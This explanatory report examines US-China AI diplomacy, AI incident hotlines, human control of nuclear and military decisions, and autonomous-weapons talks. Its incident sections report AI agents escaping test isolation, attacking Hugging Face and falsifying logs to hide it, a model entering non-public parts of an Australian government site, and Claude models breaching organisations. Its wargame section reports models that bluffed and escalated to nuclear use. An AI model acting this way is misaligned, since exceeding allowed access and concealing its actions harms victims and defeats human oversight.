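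Putin acknowledged that the document set no ambitious goals and said that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, welcomed the line on nuclear war but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy". Croucher (2026) was much harsher in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, arguing that nearly every commitment either repeated an old vow or shielded the signatories from accountability.

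The declaration does not mention AI, although Trump and Xi discussed it that day. A promise to keep people in charge of military decisions would have fitted easily beside the sentence on nuclear war, and Trump and Xi may have asked Putin to join them in making one. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. Officials could therefore still take up AI in nuclear command when they discuss nuclear risks, though the declaration does not oblige them to.

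### What each government wants

The US government wants to keep its lead in AI and avoid being surprised. "We must stay ahead," Bessent told CNBC, presenting American progress as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also claimed, wrongly, that any AI-based attack comes from those models; the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's. If the administration thinks only Chinese AI is dangerous, it has less reason to accept limits on American AI, which may be why its officials favour warnings and testing over rules. Trump says he is open to "reasonable" regulation as long as it doesn't destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

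Beijing consistently says that AI must stay under human control and benefit people. China gives up little by saying this, because the principle restricts nobody's capability and any government can claim to comply. China says less in this context about its other interests. It wants foreign chips, and it wants to be the country that developing nations turn to for AI. It also wants Washington to treat it as an equal, as the phrase both governments now use, "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", suggests.

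Both leaders rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow AI development, according to the report on their September talks. A mutual slowdown is particularly unattractive to Beijing because it would preserve the American lead. Xi might be more open to a slowdown if the deal gave China more computing power, but neither government has publicly proposed such a trade.

Russia matters to AI diplomacy because of its nuclear weapons, though it has little of the world's AI compute. Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russia has no part in the US-China dialogue and has shown no sign of seeking one. It is probably most concerned about what other countries' AI might do to its nuclear forces, for example by helping to find submarines or mobile missile launchers. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired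 in February 2026. Russia could most naturally raise this concern in three-way nuclear talks with the United States and China, if they ever begin.

### Scientists and former officials

Unofficial groups have agreed to much more than their governments have, partly because nobody has to carry out what they write. The most specific text came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings. In Beijing in March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a list of red lines. They wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its makers about such abilities. Other red lines covered weapons of mass destruction and systems that seek power.

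No government has adopted the list, and the industry has since moved closer to crossing some of its lines. Leading companies say openly that they hope to use AI to build better AI, and the break-in at Hugging Face came close to crossing, or crossed, the line on cyberattacks. Still, the scientists showed that experts from both countries could agree on what to fear in more detail than officials have in Geneva or New York.

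Another series of talks has dealt with military AI. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington has discussed AI and security with a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and in 2024 the two published a shared glossary of AI terms. The presidents' trouble over "super intelligence" suggests that governments could use such a glossary. The Tsinghua centre has also published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, which compares the two countries' policies.

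Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere held unannounced meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, before any official talks.

It is hard to trace any official decision to these meetings. Many of the Chinese participants work for state-linked institutions, so their government probably hears what was said, but they are also unlikely to stray far from official positions. The meetings' clearest contribution has been to keep discussion going. Official talks on AI stopped for more than two years after Geneva, while the scientists met again in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025.

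### A first step or close to the limit

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that U.S.-China relations allow. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither country has much reason to make concessions, VOA reported.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution expected no breakthrough in November either, but told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Chinese academics tend to be more hopeful. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" after the May summit. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, suggested to Ng that governments may prefer to build trust first on something easier, such as farm trade.

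The United States tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting and China protested, but the presidents met anyway and talked about AI. This is some evidence for the hopeful view that the two countries may be able to agree on more than they have so far, despite such disputes.

But a first step should lead to a second, and on AI that has rarely happened. No further round followed the Geneva talks. The New York session led to a promise of another round, which may have been only part of an hour of talks between two presidents. By Fudan's own test, later meetings have confirmed the dialogue several times but produced no practical cooperation that either government has made public. Farm trade may build trust, but it doesn't remove the rivalry that McGuire describes.

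McGuire is therefore probably right about the present, though the limit he describes could change. A serious accident might loosen it by giving both governments a shared danger, or tighten it if each blamed the other. A meeting on testing between technical staff, held when no presidential summit required it, would be the best evidence that he is too pessimistic.

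## Crisis communication and the handling of AI incidents

A crisis channel carries messages between governments fast enough to change a decision and lets the recipient be sure who sent them. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to build one for AI incidents. Both sides give up little, since the channel doesn't limit anyone's models. But even a channel that works perfectly doesn't help if the sender learns of the accident too late or the recipient doesn't answer, both of which have happened.

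### What the Cold War channels did

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington took almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. A second, harsher letter arrived before President Kennedy had answered the first. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened that August. It used teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Written messages gave leaders time to think and were harder to mistranslate than speech. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators tested the line every hour.

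The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces had attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and US aircraft took off from a carrier to go to it. Soviet forces could see the aircraft but could not tell why they were flying towards a war in which Moscow backed Israel's opponents. President Johnson used the hotline to explain their purpose to Moscow.

A 1971 agreement on accidental nuclear war specified what the governments had to tell each other, which the hotline agreement had not. Each side promised to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The state that owned the weapon had to try to make it harmless, and either side could ask the other to explain what had happened. An AI agreement could borrow nearly all of these terms, but it would need its own definition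 of an incident, because AI incidents are harder to define than a nuclear detonation and may involve systems owned by private companies.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller dangers. American and Soviet warships used to shadow each other at close range and rehearse attacks. The agreement forbade captains to aim guns or missiles at the other side's ships and gave them signals to announce what they were about to do. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints, and mostly kept doing so when relations were bad. Dangerous encounters became rarer, although the agreement did not reduce the size of either navy.

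In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices staffed around the clock that exchange notices in fixed formats. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) calls them a useful but limited model for AI. Agreeing on formats for AI notices would force governments to think through technical and organisational questions early. But the centres were built for governments reporting their own actions, and private companies hold most of the information about AI.

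Washington and Moscow also agreed in 2013 to use the centres for questions about cyber incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Moscow received the message but continued to deny any involvement.

### Why US-China lines went unanswered

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours phoning Chinese officials who did not pick up. The two defence ministries set up their own telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, but Beijing refused.

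The telephones worked in both 2001 and 2023. In 2001 Chinese officials probably couldn't say anything until their leaders had agreed on a position. In 2023 China deliberately refused to talk, and its defence ministry said that the American use of force had not created a proper atmosphere for talking. Beijing tends to cut off military contacts when it is angry with Washington, which is when Washington most wants them. Some Chinese strategists also fear that a reliable safety line would encourage American forces to keep operating close to China's coast.

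Differences in rank also complicate military contact. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that Hegseth, the first US defence secretary to accompany a president to China, apparently held no separate meeting with his Chinese counterpart in May 2026. The probable reason, it says, is that Washington has long avoided suggesting that China's defence minister is the right person for him to deal with. China's account of the summit called for better use of communication channels, including military ones.

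A channel also needs staff who will stay in their jobs after an election. The 2024 Geneva talks on AI did not continue under the next US president, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the United States had staffed them.

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body with regular meetings and a narrow scope. It draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. That model is sensible but not very robust. Beijing cancelled the meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. An AI channel that runs through the two countries' economic teams might survive the next military dispute, but a dispute over chips could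 close it.

### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes from its test environment into the computers that run the cranes at a Chinese port.

The company has to notice the incident and then tell Washington. Al-Sayed points out that light American regulation leaves much of this to the companies, and that some recent break-ins became known only because companies reported themselves. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. That deadline is too slow for a crisis, and the office has no channel to Beijing. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but this rule would suit the port better than a developer whose agent has entered someone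 else's network.

An official then has to decide whether the case is serious enough to pass on. Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The port incident would meet Triolo's threshold when the agent gained access, but it would not meet Chan's until the cranes stopped.

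A low threshold for alerts gives earlier warning, but officials who receive a dozen trivial alerts a month will read the next one more slowly. The governments could use two levels, sending routine notices to technical staff and urgent ones to more senior officials. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that leaders should quickly hear of any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The stakes there are unusually high because American policy may allow a nuclear response to a cyberattack.

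The port's engineers may see an intrusion from rented servers, which is little help in attributing the attack. The company has the agent's logs and can compare them with the port's once it knows what to look for. The channel should therefore carry questions as well as admissions. Beijing would send the times and technical traces of the attack, and Washington would ask American companies whether the agent was theirs. For this to work, the companies must be required to check.

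The message should be short and state which systems the agent had entered and when, whether it was still active, and what the sender was doing to stop it. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, and BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes how officials could use it to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Officials will not know all the details in the first hour, so "still under investigation" will often be the only honest choice, even though it will not reassure the recipient.

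The recipient should confirm that the message has arrived, ask questions and say whether it is holding back any response. Holding back could be hard if automated systems are already responding. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports Jiang and Sisson's warning that governments might have only minutes to decide whether an AI-caused intrusion was an attack. If the port's automated defences strike back at the American servers, the company's defences might respond before an official in either capital has read anything. Both governments would need a way to pause such responses so that they could use the channel to prevent damage as well as explain it afterwards.

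Each side can usually contain the incident on its own. The company shuts down the agent and cancels any passwords it has stolen, while the port disconnects the affected machines. If the agent had copied itself to computers in both countries, the two sides would have to share ways of recognising it, which would reveal something about how each defends its networks. An open-weight model would be harder still to contain, because the developer cannot switch off copies that other people are running.

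### What is settled about the 2026 channel

The US and Chinese governments have publicly settled little beyond the decision to have a channel. Before the September summit, the US proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes a broad version in which each government might warn the other of rogue AI operating anywhere in the world, and of any action by an autonomous system that could look like an attack. According to the article, it was unclear how much China wanted this.

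By November the channel was described more narrowly. *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the two countries were still developing the channel on 12 November and that it would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models. If that wording is exact, neither government would have to report a dangerous system it had spotted in a third country.

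Five days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public still didn't know who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. Neither president's statements in Shenzhen on 19 November filled these gaps.

Staffing may be the easiest gap to close. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. CAISI would be an obvious place for them in the United States, since its staff already test both countries' models. Treasury officials could arrange the channel, but they would be poorly qualified to interpret server logs during an emergency.

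Protecting information is harder. Triolo told VOA that the channel's survival will depend on it. A useful warning about the port would explain how the agent got in, which would reveal to Beijing what American models can do and a method that might work against other targets. Chan thinks cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details. For the channel, the governments could agree on what a warning must contain and make everything else optional. They could also promise not to base sanctions on a warning, because otherwise lawyers will advise saying as little as possible.

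In Shenzhen, Xi suggested regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism among China, the United States and Russia, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The three presidents left it out of their declaration, and Xi does not seem to have tied it to AI. Its one real advantage for AI would be that Beijing could question both other governments at once if a Russian AI agent attacked a Chinese network through American servers. But Moscow would also receive any warning about a flaw in Chinese systems, so the sender would probably leave out the most useful part. Washington and Moscow already have a hotline and risk reduction centres. The American-Chinese link is the weakest of the three, and those two governments could strengthen it without Russia.

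### Two incidents that a channel would have missed

Hugging Face is an American platform where developers, including many Chinese ones, publish open-weight models. OpenAI's agents attacked it from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. In its *Brief independent investigation*, the research organisation METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *Incident Technical Report* (2026).

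In the other incident, an OpenAI model opened non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. According to EconoTimes, the company said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

| | Hugging Face | Australian health portal |
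|---|---|---|
| Victim | An American company | A third government |
| Delay before OpenAI knew | 9 days from the start of the attack | 1 to 3 months |
| Triolo's trigger (unauthorised access in either country) | Met | Not met |
| Chan's trigger (serious physical or economic harm) | Probably not met | Not met |
| What Washington could have told Beijing at the time | Nothing before 20 July | Nothing before August |

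If the agents had attacked a Chinese platform instead, Beijing would have traced the attack to American servers and asked Washington about it. Washington would have asked the companies, and OpenAI might have replied in good faith that it knew of nothing. The first message over the new channel would then have been a denial that OpenAI had to contradict a few days later. VOA adds that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so even a careful company could have misled its own government.

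If the health portal had been Chinese, the channel would have gone unused all summer. No law could have changed that before August, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the incident, and only better monitoring of its own agents would have helped. Once OpenAI found out, there was a further delay of between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August that was. A duty to report could have cut this delay to a day or two. Other companies have been slow as well. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations* (2026).

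Al-Sayed concludes that a channel modelled on the nuclear centres is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies. She is nearly right about accidents like these two. Even without regulation, Beijing could ask about an attack and learn that Washington was investigating. That would be better than silence, but it would offer little reassurance after a week.

### The Chinese ship

Governments can also cause AI incidents. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered details of a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn this into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Armed Americans were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely and found the mistake. Ynetnews'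 *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* takes this account from CNN, which relied on unnamed sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not comment.

Biddle (2026) complains in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that few people noticed this case while the industry was arguing about rogue AI. The complaint is fair, and it applies to the channel too. Washington had no accident to report, because it believed the intelligence. Asking Beijing about the cargo might have exposed the error, but a government that suspects smuggling will rarely alert the ship's home country first. If the boarding had gone ahead, urgent calls would have gone through ordinary diplomatic and military contacts, and Chinese officials did not take such calls in 2001 or 2023. Officials could even have argued that this was not an AI incident, since the chatbot had only made a mistake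 and people had made the decision.

### When a warning is false, or sounds false

Authentication proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true. A government that had ordered an attack would also say that its AI did it by accident.

A rough calculation shows how serious this is. Suppose Beijing discovers an intrusion from American servers and puts the chance that Washington ordered it at 20%. If Washington did order it, there is an 80% chance that it has a cover story ready and quickly reports an accident. If it really was an accident, there is only a 50% chance of a quick report, because the company may not have noticed yet. When the report arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate becomes

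(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.29.

The warning has made Beijing more suspicious, because a guilty government is better prepared to send it than an innocent one. Slow reporting by companies therefore delays honest warnings and makes prompt ones harder to believe.

A warning reassures only if an innocent government is more likely to send it than a guilty one. Suppose Washington also hands over the agent's logs and a complete list of the machines it entered, so that Chinese engineers can remove it. An attacker would be reluctant to reveal this. If a guilty government would do so 10% of the time and an innocent one 40%, Beijing's estimate of the probability that Washington is guilty falls from 20% to about 6%. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is also persuasive, because few attackers reveal an intrusion that is still working. But these are the details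 that governments most want to protect, and a warning that leaves them out is the least convincing kind, even though it is the safest to send.

A government could also abuse the channel. It might admit to a small intrusion to draw attention away from a larger one, or falsely report a rogue AI agent in the other side's power grid and watch which systems the engineers disconnect. In 1962 Khrushchev used Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, to falsely assure the Kennedys that the weapons going to Cuba were only defensive. A government that lies about small incidents will soon lose credibility, which gives it a reason to be honest most of the time, but also to save the lie for a real crisis.

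Forgeries from outside the channel are a separate danger. The Bulgarian site Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* summarises an article by Erin Dumbacher in *Foreign Affairs*, which describes a fake video from 2022 of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. She fears that a better fake could convince a nuclear-armed leader that an attack was coming. A working channel would let the leader check with the other side directly, and it helps more if officials use it regularly and know what a normal message looks like. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for Washington and Beijing to acquire "a habit of talking". A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China suggests joint or parallel exercises based on imagined AI incidents. Such exercises would also show, without the risks of a real crisis,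 whether officials answer when the other side contacts them.

### Language models as leaders in wargames

Officials under time pressure may ask a language model what a warning means or how to answer it. No government has said that it lets a model make such decisions, but the Chinese ship shows that a model can shape what the people in charge believe. Several researchers have put models in the place of leaders in simulated crises to see how the models act.

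*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) is the best-known early study. It tested five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each game, copies of one model ran eight invented countries and chose their actions over 14 turns. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios, which began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated, often in sudden, hard-to-predict jumps, and tended to start arms races. In rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which a ministry would be unlikely to use.

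Two later studies qualify these findings. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and OpenAI models responded to an imaginary US-China crisis. The models agreed with the experts on many points but differed on particular actions, and their choices depended on whether they first simulated a discussion. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated Rivera's game with two simple changes that any user could make, and escalation fell substantially. At least some of the aggression in such games therefore comes from how people set up the model.

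In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way, however badly it was losing. The models also bluffed, announcing one intention and acting on another.

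ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* describes models in wargames as more trigger-happy than humans. Payne's games alone cannot support that comparison, because no people played them. Twenty-one games between two invented states is also a small sample. A model that detects it is in a game may use weapons that it would advise a real president against using. None of the three models was among the strongest by late 2026, and their successors may not behave the same way, or any better.

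Two of Payne's results are relevant to crisis channels. In 86% of the games, some action went further than the model had intended, which is the kind of accident a warning is meant to explain. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. If models advise governments in a real crisis, a channel that gives them a few more hours may be more valuable than its designers expect. A government should also make sure that an official reads the other side's original message before a model summarises it.

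## Commitments to keep humans in control of weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should stay in control of nuclear weapons. In November 2026, Trump and Xi reportedly agreed to the same principle for major military operations. The principle is easy to accept, since hardly anyone wants a machine to start a war. It is much harder to say what the person in charge has to do beyond confirming a computer's conclusions, which adds little on its own.

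### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported that the United States had launched a missile. It soon reported four more and rated the warning highly reliable. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were very bad.

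Petrov reported a false alarm because he didn't think the Americans would start a war with only five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable, and the ground radars showed nothing. He later said he had been about 50% sure he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had fooled the satellites. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for the radars too, so accounts that he single-handedly saved the world are probably exaggerated. But a different report from him would have left Soviet leaders with a few minutes to decide whether they were under attack.

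A rough calculation shows why such alarms are hard to judge. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. On a quiet night, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, an alarm raises that chance to only about 1%. In a crisis, when the chance is 1 in 100, the same alarm raises it to 91%. If a second, independent system of the same quality detects nothing, the chance drops to 9%.

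Petrov could make this kind of judgment because he knew what both the radars and the satellites showed, and he knew the satellites' weaknesses. An AI system could merge all the sensor data into one estimate, which might be more accurate most of the time. But an officer who sees only "91%" can't tell whether the radars agree. Human control of early warning therefore requires officers to see the separate reports and have time to compare them. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15. Ground radars detect a missile only after it rises above their horizon, so waiting for them uses up much of that time.

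### Intelligence, advice and release

Intelligence analysts usually have more time. AI can search satellite images for mobile launchers, or intercepted messages for signs that a rival is preparing to attack, and its findings affect how a government interprets the next alarm. An American intelligence review, declassified in 2015, describes an early example. In the early 1980s, the KGB used a computer model to reduce about 40,000 pieces of data to a single score for Soviet strength relative to American strength. The KGB used this score to judge whether Washington might be tempted to strike first. A low score would make officials more inclined to believe a later alarm.

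Human control at this stage requires analysts who can, and do, trace a conclusion back to its sources. The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo circulated even though a human wrote it. Testing can't fully solve the problem either. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that there is little data for training or testing AI for nuclear command, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. Someone could also tamper with the training data to make the system ignore a particular threat, and perhaps nobody would notice until that threat appeared.

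Leaders who receive a warning also need advice on how to respond. RSIS warns that a model's recommendations can look more objective than a person's, so officials under pressure may rely on them too much. If a model lists three ways to retaliate and leaves out waiting, its list has already shaped much of the decision. To keep control, leaders would need some options from advisers who had not used the model and someone assigned to argue against it, but they may have neither when only ten minutes remain. The wargame in which GPT-5.2 escalated sharply when it faced a deadline is a further reason for caution.

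Human control is easiest to define at the last stage, the release of the weapons. No machine should be able to produce a valid launch order, and only people should be able to carry one out. In an American missile launch centre, for example, two officers must turn their keys together.

Even in nuclear command, having a person in the system can provide little human control. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system that would retaliate if an attack killed the country's leaders. Perimeter, the system they put into service in 1985, instead kept a few officers in a deep bunker. They were to launch if they had lost contact with the leadership and sensors had detected nuclear explosions, and they would have had nobody to consult if both signals were wrong.

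### What Biden and Xi promised

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this wording in their separate accounts of the meeting, and the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes it.

The promise between Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could let AI detect an attack, assess the enemy's intentions and draw up the president's options, and still keep the promise if a person chose among them. Britain and France have a broader policy, which the General Assembly also quotes. They promise human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear weapons. "Informing" would cover much of what Petrov did. The United States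 had used similar language in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, so its own commitment was already broader than the one Biden accepted from Xi.

China probably would not have agreed to more than the narrower wording. At a September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, it had declined to endorse a document that included the broader wording. Russia has made no comparable public promise.

### The Shenzhen understanding

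The promise of 19 November 2026 is much less certain, because all the detail comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. VOA reports that the promise did not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks. Xi's only published words on the subject were a general appeal to keep AI under human control.

Bessent described the understanding in three ways in one CNBC interview. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and, in the same sentence, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later, as The Straits Times also reports, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers every military decision, the second only major actions, and the third only the start of a major operation. Under the third, a general could order an offensive and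 leave AI to choose every target in it.

"Major" would surely include an invasion or a nuclear strike, but it might not include a cyberattack on a port or a single shot by an air-defence battery. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a returning British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the computer's identification and fired, killing both airmen. No military would call one defensive shot a major operation, but a similar shot at a Chinese aircraft near Taiwan could start a war.

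The Patriot crew were also "involved". The word could mean that a person examines the evidence for each attack, has a few seconds to stop an attack the machine has already chosen, or merely approved the rules a month earlier. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza had often spent about 20 seconds on each person that a system called Lavender had marked as a target. By that account, a human would still have been involved in every strike. The Israeli army disputed the report.

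Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide and act faster than their enemies. An army with that goal has a reason to keep each human check short. Liao fears that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders will come to rely on AI recommendations in wartime.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

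Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which the Shenzhen understanding may not cover at all. These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that whoever switches one on may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Some of these weapons don't use AI, and many military drones aren't autonomous, because a pilot controls them remotely.

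The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, said that India, Israel, Russia and the United States had repeatedly used the consensus requirement to stop negotiations on binding rules.

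AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the members agreed in September 2026 on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. The CCW's Review Conference then had to decide in November what to do with the text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year, and nearly 100 countries pushed for one. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Russia's procedural objections also forced several meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week.

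The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called the compromise a missed opportunity. The committee wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

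The compromise moves the talks forward, because the experts now have a text and a deadline. But the consensus rule hasn't changed, so the same governments can still refuse to make the result binding in 2028.

Bessent had described the Shenzhen understanding on television hours before the conference ended. The American positions are compatible if "major" has a narrow meaning. Under that meaning, a drone that finds and destroys a truck on its own is not launching a major military operation, even if a thousand drones do the same that day.

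### Declarations and UN votes

The United States has sometimes favoured voluntary rules. In 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. These states promise to test their systems, to train operators not to trust them too readily, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first draft also included a commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the final version left it out.

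The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, known as REAIM, for "responsible AI in the military domain". The United States and China both supported a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the more detailed Seoul document of 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text. The United States and China did not sign.

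UN votes show a similar American retreat. The 2025 results in the table are from the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The two earlier results are votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee, reported in the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

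| Subject and year | For, against, abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | For | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI, 2024 | 165, 2, 6 | For | For | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | Against | For | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Abstained | Against |

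The United States changed its vote after Trump took office. Its delegation warned that the resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). In October 2026, 163 states backed another committee resolution, which called for negotiations on autonomous weapons.

The nuclear resolution got the least support, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. It goes well beyond the Biden–Xi statement by demanding human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command and communications system, including any AI in it. The Assembly also urged nuclear powers to publish doctrines affirming this. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, RSIS reports, and China abstained for similar reasons. Russia said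 the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first.

The Western objection has some merit, since AI that could tell an alarm was caused by sunlight on clouds would have helped Petrov. But the resolution doesn't ban such systems, and Britain and France were already committed to most of what it asked for. They may have disliked the principle less than the idea of other states supervising their nuclear forces.

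### Why nobody can check

Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but they can't show whether a person or a program makes the decision to fire. If an officer at a command post must press a key before a missile battery fires, engineers could change one setting so that the battery fires unless the officer objects within ten seconds. The building, the screens and the officer would look the same as before. Even an inspector who read all the software couldn't rule out an update the next day.

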